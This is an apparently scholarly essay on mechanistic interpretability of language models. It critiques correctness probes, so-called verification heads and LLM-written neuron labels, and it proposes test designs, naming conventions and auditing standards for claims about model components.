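Several studies have found that a simple probe can predict from a model's activations whether an answer is right, but this does not by itself show that the model is checking the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether each answer a model reached during its reasoning was correct. Most had an AUC above 0.7, and one exceeded 0.9 on competition mathematics. Stopping the reasoning once a probe's confidence was high enough cut token use by 24% without reducing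 accuracy.

The probes worked less well on a different kind of problem. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on grade-school mathematics had an AUC of 0.82 on similar problems and 0.56 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the logic puzzles reached only 0.67 on them, so the signal on those puzzles was weaker to begin with. The probes could also predict an answer's correctness well before the model had written it. There is no answer to check at that point, so the probes must partly detect something else, such as how well the reasoning is going or how hard the problem is.

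Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found the same in smaller samples. A probe on the first step of Qwen2.5 3B's reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of 0.79. To control for difficulty, they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In most of the ordinary models, the probe still gave the wrong attempts higher error scores. It showed no such difference in a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

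They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. Subtracting the probe's "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Blending in activations from a correct attempt reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero and made its output incoherent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how well the reasoning went but doesn't influence it. The small effect of subtraction fits that conclusion. The failed blending adds little evidence, because a patch that stops the model from writing sensible text can't show what any particular signal does.

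Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested the idea on a puzzle very similar to Lee's. They trained a three-million-parameter model from scratch to search for Countdown solutions and to mark each point where it gave up and went back. By the end of the model's reasoning, a probe could predict with an AUC of about 0.94 whether the answer was right. But adding "correctness" directions to the attention heads hardly helped. In the best cases, it corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 or 4 correct ones wrong.

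Lee and colleagues found that adding their probe's direction could change the model's output. In one example, the target was 46 and the altered model reached 52, but it wrote, "Yes, we got it!" The two results are compatible, though they seemed very different, because a direction can control the model's verdict without helping it find the right answer. In this example, it made the verdict wrong. A probe that predicts the word "this" in Countdown may have detected only that the model was about to declare success.

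Probes for correctness may also pick up the format of the text, as the usual probes for evaluations did in Devbunova's study. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a case where probes distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy from format alone.

### Four missing tests

The two studies of heads show that small models depend on certain heads when they judge arithmetic. Someone would need to examine those heads on other tasks to learn whether they are dedicated to checking.

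| Test | Lee and colleagues | Bertolazzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matching numbers with nothing to check | No | No |
| Checking with no number to match | No | No, but with a repeated wrong number, matching doesn't help |
| Damage to unrelated copying tasks | No | No |
| Comparison with random heads | Five sets of each size, from the whole model | One set for each model, mostly from other layers |

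Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only checking against the prompt, while many tasks require a model to check answers against its general knowledge. Their format makes copying easy to test, because after each failed attempt the model has to copy the target into a phrase such as "(not 28)". If the three heads fetch the target for any purpose, keeping them switched off for the next few tokens should make the model write the wrong number there. If they contribute only to the verdict, the model should still copy the target correctly.

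The three verification heads could also be compared with random heads from the same layer, as in Huang's comparison. Layer 17 of the Countdown model has 13 other heads, which make 286 possible sets of three, few enough to test them all. Sets of three drawn from the other 30 target-reading heads would be an even stricter comparison. If many of those sets also disabled verification when switched off, there would be little reason to single out the original three.

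### A design that separates checking, matching and correctness

A factorial design can independently vary whether the prompt includes a request for a check, whether the two numbers match, and whether the final number is right. Four short texts cover every combination of the last two factors.

| | Numbers match | Numbers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Final number right | 5 + 8 = 13. So Jane has 13 apples. | 5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 13 apples. |
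| Final number wrong | 5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 16 apples. | 5 + 8 = 13. So Jane has 16 apples. |

Each text comes after one of two instructions, "Check whether the final number is right" or "Find out which fruit Jane has", which makes eight conditions. The instruction has to come first because, if it came after the text, every head would process the numbers identically in both cases. Other problems, such as 7 + 9, should reverse the roles of the two numbers, so that 16 is right and 13 is wrong. Otherwise a head that responds to "16" could look like an error detector.

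The researcher measures the head's attention from the final number to the equation's result, and also the size of its output at that position. Write $r_{13,16}$ for the average response when the equation says 13 and the final sentence says 16. For one instruction, the effects are

$$\text{matching} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(r_{13,13} + r_{16,16}) - (r_{16,13} + r_{13,16})\right]$$

$$\text{correctness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(r_{13,13} + r_{16,13}) - (r_{16,16} + r_{13,16})\right]$$

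A head might instead respond to whether the equation is correct. This would appear as an interaction between matching and correctness, because $(r_{13,13} - r_{16,13}) - (r_{16,16} - r_{13,16})$ compares the texts with a correct equation to those with a wrong one.

At least four explanations of a "verification head" are plausible, and they predict different results:

| What the head does | Its response to the final number | What removing it harms |
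|---|---|---|
| Matches numbers anywhere | Depends on matching, under both instructions | Any task that involves spotting a repeated number |
| Compares numbers only during a check | Depends on matching, but only under the instruction to check | Only checks that compare two written numbers |
| Registers whether the answer is right | Depends on correctness, whether or not the numbers match | Checks of every kind, even with no number to match |
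| Reads the earlier number | Strong attention in all eight conditions | Any task that needs the earlier number, including copying |

The results for L12H2 already fit the first two explanations and count against the last two, because its attention depended on whether the digits matched, not on whether they were correct. Only the instruction about fruit can distinguish between the first two. For Lee's three heads, all four explanations are still possible.

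Asking about fruit may not stop the model from checking the sum anyway. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that a model can evaluate an answer without being asked. The design therefore needs a few texts that make matching or checking impossible:

| Condition | Text | Alternative ending |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with nothing to check | The airport bus is number 16. Jane is waiting for bus 16. | bus 13 |
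| Checking with no number to match | Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more. So Jane has 13 apples. | 16 apples |
| Copying | Jane's ticket is number 4716. Type Jane's ticket number again: | none |

Jane can wait for any bus, so neither ending of the first text is an error. If a head links the two 16s there as strongly as it does in the arithmetic problems, it is matching numbers in general. In the second text, the answer appears nowhere else, so a head that responds differently to 13 and 16 must be using the sum. The copying task matters mainly for the removal experiments.

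For the Countdown model, a researcher can write an attempt into the model's reasoning and see which verdict follows. With 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the attempts could be:

| Attempt | True result | Verdict if the model matches | Verdict if it recalculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 | 28 | this works | this works |
| 40 + 14 − 20 = 28 | 34 | this works | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 = 34 | 28 | not 28 | this works |
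| 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 | 34 | not 28 | not 28 |

The second and third attempts distinguish between the two explanations. The transcript in which the model rejected 87 − 38 − 3 is a natural example of the third kind. Removing the three heads and running the same attempts would show whether the heads affect the verdict only when the written result matches the target. If the target were stated as "four times seven", the prompt would contain no 28 to match.

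The test needs a slight change for long reasoning, because the answer may appear many times. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which tests models that grade other models' mathematics, uses two suitable conditions. One changes only the final answer, and the other replaces the right answer with the same wrong number everywhere in the reasoning. If the grader accepts more solutions in the second condition, it must be rewarding consistency. Removing suspected matching heads from the grader should then shrink the difference in acceptance between the two conditions.

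In the check with no number to match, a small model that accepts the same wrong number twice will probably also accept "16 apples" when there is no equation. A lack of damage would then mean as little as it did for DistilGPT2's additions. The test needs a model that can already do the task reasonably well. Phi-3 Mini would be a sensible place to start, because it caught far more of the repeated errors than the other three models.

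## Choosing and reporting a name

Until someone runs these tests, writers still need a name for the three heads in the Countdown model. Quirke recommends that any claim about a component's role "name the exact evidence" behind it. In practice, that means writing the claim before choosing the name.

### Wording the claim

1. Identify the component by its model, version, layer and number.
2. List each result with the prompts and controls that produced it.
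3. Find every row of the table below that the results satisfy, and write a sentence for each.
4. State which tasks and kinds of text the tests covered.
5. Mention any rival description that the results don't rule out.
6. Describe a result that would show the claim to be wrong. If no result could, the claim is too vague.

The sentences in the table are about head 12.3, the invented head that reads "maison" when the model is about to write "house". T stands for translation.

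| Result | What one may write | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The head responds on prompts for T | Active during T | Head 12.3 is active when the model translates French into English. |
| It responds more than on matched prompts for another task | More active during T than during U | Head 12.3 responds more strongly to translation prompts than to matched summary prompts. |
| A probe can read X from its output, and does much worse on a control task | Contains information about X | A probe can tell from head 12.3's output which French word the model will translate next. |
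| Removing it harms T more than removing random heads from the same layer does | Matters for T | The model translates these texts less accurately without head 12.3. |
| Removing it harms T more than other tasks the model does equally well | Matters more for T than for U | Removing head 12.3 harms translation more than summarizing. |
| Restoring it at certain positions repairs the damage | Contributes at those positions | Head 12.3 contributes while the model writes the English text. |
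| Its activation changes the answer to another prompt, and matched controls don't | Carries X into other prompts | Head 12.3's output carries the choice of word into other translation prompts. |
| A rule predicts where it reads and what it writes on new prompts for T | Performs operation O during T | During translation, head 12.3 reads the source word that corresponds to the next word and makes its translation more likely. |
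| The same rule holds in other tasks, and the head does little where the rule predicts no effect | Performs operation O, including outside T | Head 12.3 does this in translations and summaries, and has little effect when the source has no corresponding word. |

A head can satisfy a later row without satisfying an earlier one. For example, a head may perform the operation even though removing it does no harm, because a backup takes over.

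No row of the table supports the name "translation head", meaning a head that does nothing else. To justify that name, the team would need to find that the head is inactive in several other tasks that need the same operation, and that removing it does not harm performance on them. Even then, they could safely say only that it "reads corresponding words in translations but not in summaries or paraphrases", because there are always more tasks to try.

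For the Countdown model, the steps lead to something like this:

In a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Countdown, removing heads L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14 makes the model reject correct solutions. The heads may compare the result with the target, or they may only fetch the target. Nobody has tested them on tasks that involve no checking.

Verbs and adjectives can overstate a result as easily as names can. "Encodes" suggests that the model uses the information, which a probe can't show. "Specialized" implies a comparison with other tasks, so those tasks need to be listed.

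### For and against task-role names

The name "verification heads" is easier to remember than a paragraph like the one about the Countdown heads. The circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* has 26 heads, and a discussion that used only their numbers would be very hard to follow. A task-role name also records how someone located the head, so a researcher who reads "answer selection head" knows to start with multiple-choice questions.

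Often a task-role name is the best one available, because nobody knows what operation the component performs. Even Luger and colleagues' close study left some heads without a clear description. A mechanism name chosen before that study would have been a guess, and readers would probably have trusted it more than a task-role name because it sounds like the result of closer study. Bad names also don't always last, and "copy suppression" replaced "negative name mover" in about a year.

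The case against is that readers mistake the label for an explanation, as McDermott warned about UNDERSTAND, and later papers repeat it without its original limits. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes GPT-2's circuit for the sentences about the store as including "specialized components for duplicate-detection and inhibition". The original experiments showed only that these heads matter in one family of sentences, which does not establish that they are specialized. The passage does warn that the circuit breaks when the syntax changes slightly, but a reader could easily apply that warning to the circuit and not to the names of its parts.

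*HydraHead* (2026) calls the circuit's seven classes of head the "canonical worked example" and cites them to support a new architecture designed around the functions of heads. The study analyzes its own model, so a wrong name in GPT-2 would not directly affect the design, but assigning each head a single function might. *Beyond Components* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this practice, reporting that separate directions inside head 9.6, one of the name movers, have distinct functions. It calls these functions semantic separation, entity salience and sequence initialization, but those labels also need testing.

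On balance, a task-role name does little harm as a nickname in the study that introduces it, where readers can easily check the prompts, but it does more harm in a summary or a later paper, which often gives only the name.

### One label for every task

In 2005 the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed a way to avoid task-role names. The philosopher Klein describes their argument in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*. Their example was the supposed word-form area in the left fusiform gyrus, which is also active when people name pictures or patches of color, or read braille. Price and Friston wanted a label that "explains all patterns of activation", and suggested "sensorimotor integration". If every region had such a label, researchers could infer the operation from the active region and predict the active region from the operation.

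Klein accepts that the label is true but finds it too vague to be useful. Nearly all of the cortex integrates sensation and action at some level of description, so the label can't explain why reading engages this region and not another. It's also hard to think of a theory of reading that the label would contradict. He compares the region to a piston in a diesel truck. Usually the piston helps to drive the truck, but during engine braking it compresses air and slows the truck down. According to Klein, the most general description covering both roles is that the piston speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps it steady, which is true of everything under the hood.

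The piston is a less convincing counterexample than it looks, because "transfers force between the gas in the cylinder and the crankshaft" covers both of its uses and does not apply to the radiator. Klein's general description fails because it lists what the piston does for the truck rather than what the piston itself does. Price and Friston's proposal therefore works best when the label describes an operation precisely enough to exclude most other parts, as "copy suppression" does.

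For a brain region, such a label may not exist. In *The Interactive Account of ventral occipitotemporal contributions to reading* (2011), Price and Devlin wrote that it is "difficult to find a functional label" for all the responses of the area that includes the supposed word region. The area can respond more to words than to consonant strings when people just look at them, and more to consonant strings when the task demands close attention. Price and Devlin attribute such reversals to signals from other regions, which differ from task to task. Before their 2005 proposal, Friston and Price took a similar view in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function* (2001), arguing that what any cortical area represents depends on its interactions with other areas.

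Price and Devlin also warn against naming single neurons too narrowly. Their example is a hypothetical neuron that responds to a vertical line ending in a curve. It would respond to the letter J, but just as well to an umbrella handle or an elephant's trunk, so "J-detector" would be too narrow a name.

Attention heads are easier to label than brain regions in one respect, because a researcher can record everything a head receives and hold its weights fixed. But the effect of a head's output still depends on the rest of the model, so a general label is safer for the operation the head performs than for that effect.

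### A neutral identifier with a stated scope

Klein instead proposes saying "the function of R in context C is F", where R is a region. Someone who later sees R active may infer F only if the new situation falls within C. For an attention head, this means using a neutral identifier such as L23H12 and stating which prompts the finding is based on. Quirke describes that head in roughly this way, as supporting the answer at answer positions in Qwen's arithmetic prompts, and declines to define a general class of heads from this description.

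Three heads or groups of heads with later results make it possible to test this compromise.

| Task-based name | Identifier with a scope | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative name mover | GPT-2 small 10.7: lowers the right name in sentences about giving | It lowers predicted repeats of many kinds of token |
| Arithmetic head | Qwen2.5 7B L23H12: needed at answer positions in arithmetic prompts | Removing it also harms other prompts, mostly clock times |
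| S-inhibition heads | Three heads in GPT-2 Medium: steer copying away from the repeated name | With the right input, they also suppress wrong colors |

All three scoped descriptions are still true, but each name turned out to be too narrow. The descriptions are still true because their claims were so limited, and none of them would have helped anyone predict the later result. The compromise prevents false beliefs but doesn't provide the missing explanation.

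It also has practical drawbacks. Head numbers mean nothing in another model, so comparing models requires a descriptive word. A scope also depends on the researcher's judgment of which tasks are alike. Klein points out that this judgment can be wrong, because two tasks that look like versions of one another may engage different networks. For example, "checking arithmetic" could cover both the Countdown puzzles and the solutions about Jane's apples, yet the models may handle them differently.

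It makes sense to use the component's identifier and scope in the title, abstract and main claims, and to keep any nickname for the discussion. Nam and colleagues' terms for heads, "facilitating", "interfering" and "irrelevant", work well here if the paper always names the task alongside them. L11.H4 is then "facilitating for antonyms, interfering for two rule-following tasks", which readers are unlikely to mistake for a description of the operation it performs.

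### Labels written by language models

Researchers can debate the name of one head, but a model has too many neurons and features to discuss each one, so language models write most of those labels. The usual method is to collect the passages on which a neuron or feature is most active, show them to a language model, and ask it for a short description.

The examples that activate a component most strongly depend on which texts researchers search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neurons in the last layer of the language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, it was most active on sentences that begin with a date, and in novels, on sentences about people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. The neurons in the study averaged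 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people independently look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron in BERT, 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in BERT's activations, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron stands for anything. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several collections of text.

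Two years later, GPT-4 had written labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each label came with a simulation score. GPT-4 read the label, predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of ten passages, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the real activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and tested each label in both directions:

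- On words and phrases that fit the label, the neuron was active only 64% of the time.
- Of the words and phrases that activated the neuron, only 50% fit the label.

A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day. The team also replaced neurons' activations to test whether the model's answers changed as the labels implied, and found little or no such effect.

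Labels like these can score well because of how the ten passages were chosen. Five contained the neuron's strongest activations and five were random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The label fails only if "2001" turns up in a random passage. If a share $p$ of passages contain it, the chance is

$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

For $p = 0.1\%$, that is about 0.5%, so the wrong label nearly always gets a perfect score.

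### Where the label predicts no activity

The opposite error matters more for task-role names. Suppose a component labeled "checks arithmetic" actually responds to any repeated number. It is active on worked sums and inactive on random passages from recipes or news reports, which seldom repeat a number, so the label passes. The label would fail only on a text such as the one in which Jane waits for bus 16, where a number appears twice but there is nothing to check. Random passages are too easy a test because they usually involve neither the task nor the operation. A good test uses passages that need the operation but don't involve the task, along with passages that activate the component only weakly.

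*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows GPT-4o ten examples with the strongest activation and fifteen with none, so that it can compare them. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) bases its description on up to five of the strongest examples, then checks it against new positive examples and random negative ones. The first method's instructions forbid lists of possible explanations, and the second's demand "no hedging". Both therefore rule out a label like "repeated numbers, or possibly checking", even though the evidence may not support a more definite one.

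Other methods collect better evidence. *ADAG* (2026) asks for one description of what makes a neuron active and another of what it contributes to the output. This would help separate copying heads from suppressing heads, which may read the same tokens. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has an AI agent propose a description, test it and revise it. Such an agent could write the passage about the bus on its own, if instructed to look for cases where the label should fail.

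A rule can pass some scoring tests without using the label. Besides simulation, researchers use detection, in which a language model judges whether any part of a passage fits the label, and fuzzing, in which it judges whether certain marked words do. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. The software had cropped each activating passage around the token that activated the feature most strongly, and that token was exactly in the middle 91% of the time. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was 98% accurate, while the language models that read the labels were 84% accurate. The 98% is an average of the rule's accuracy on passages where the correct answer was "yes" and on those where it was "no".

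Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. If the marks in the negative passages fell at random instead, the rule's accuracy would be 88%, and its lead over the language models would no longer be clear. But a rule that only counted the marks, and so didn't depend on where they fell, was 97% accurate.

The language models didn't necessarily exploit the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. To see what the labels contribute, Chen cut new passages at random points and had Jev, a commercial model, predict the activity of 49 features. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels evidently carry information, but a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in activity. Chen recommends reporting every score beside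 that of the best rule that doesn't use the label.

### Proposals for auditing

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a description of a component is a hypothesis until someone tests it, and that researchers have commonly presented such hypotheses as conclusions. Its suggested tests include predicting activity on new inputs, explaining unusual failures, and replacing part of a network with a handmade part based on the description. It also recommends that researchers agree on a few networks to study in depth, as biologists do with fruit flies, and test their methods on networks whose workings are already known.

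Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call for a shared auditing system. Quirke is one of the authors. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks perform a mathematical operation, until a third study showed that both were partly right. Their proposal has three parts:

- a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers
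- guidelines that grow out of those discussions
- a record of the evidence and assumptions on which each claim depends

The last part would help most with inherited names. A later mention of "inhibition heads" would link back to the sentences that support the name, and if a replication failed, every claim that relied on the original result would be flagged. Two of the draft guidelines also apply to labels. One is to prefer descriptions of operations or causes to humanlike stories. The other is to compare automatic labels with labels for randomly initialized models, since those labels can look just as meaningful.

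Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a smaller change, in which researchers would state whether a claim is causal, how the evidence supports it, which assumptions it needs, how they tested at least one of them, and what would follow if one failed. Activation patching, for example, relies on the assumption that the patch doesn't open a normally unused route through the model. None of the ten well-known papers Lin and Liu checked had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. They report the same absence in a larger set of 30, but the two coders of that set worked mainly from titles and abstracts, so they may have missed such sections in the full papers.

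One objection is that the field is too young for standards, and that rigid ones would discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. The platform also needs many volunteers, though researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. Lin and Liu's proposal seems easier to adopt because it needs only a paragraph from each paper's authors.

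Neither proposal yet deals directly with task-role names. Lan and colleagues include a sample checklist for claims about circuits, which covers whether the parts are necessary and sufficient, whether the result holds on new data, and whether it is stable across random seeds. It has no item about other tasks, so heads with the wrong name could pass every item. Auditors could catch this by asking authors to list the other tasks they tried, the result on each, and at least one input on which the name predicts no effect.
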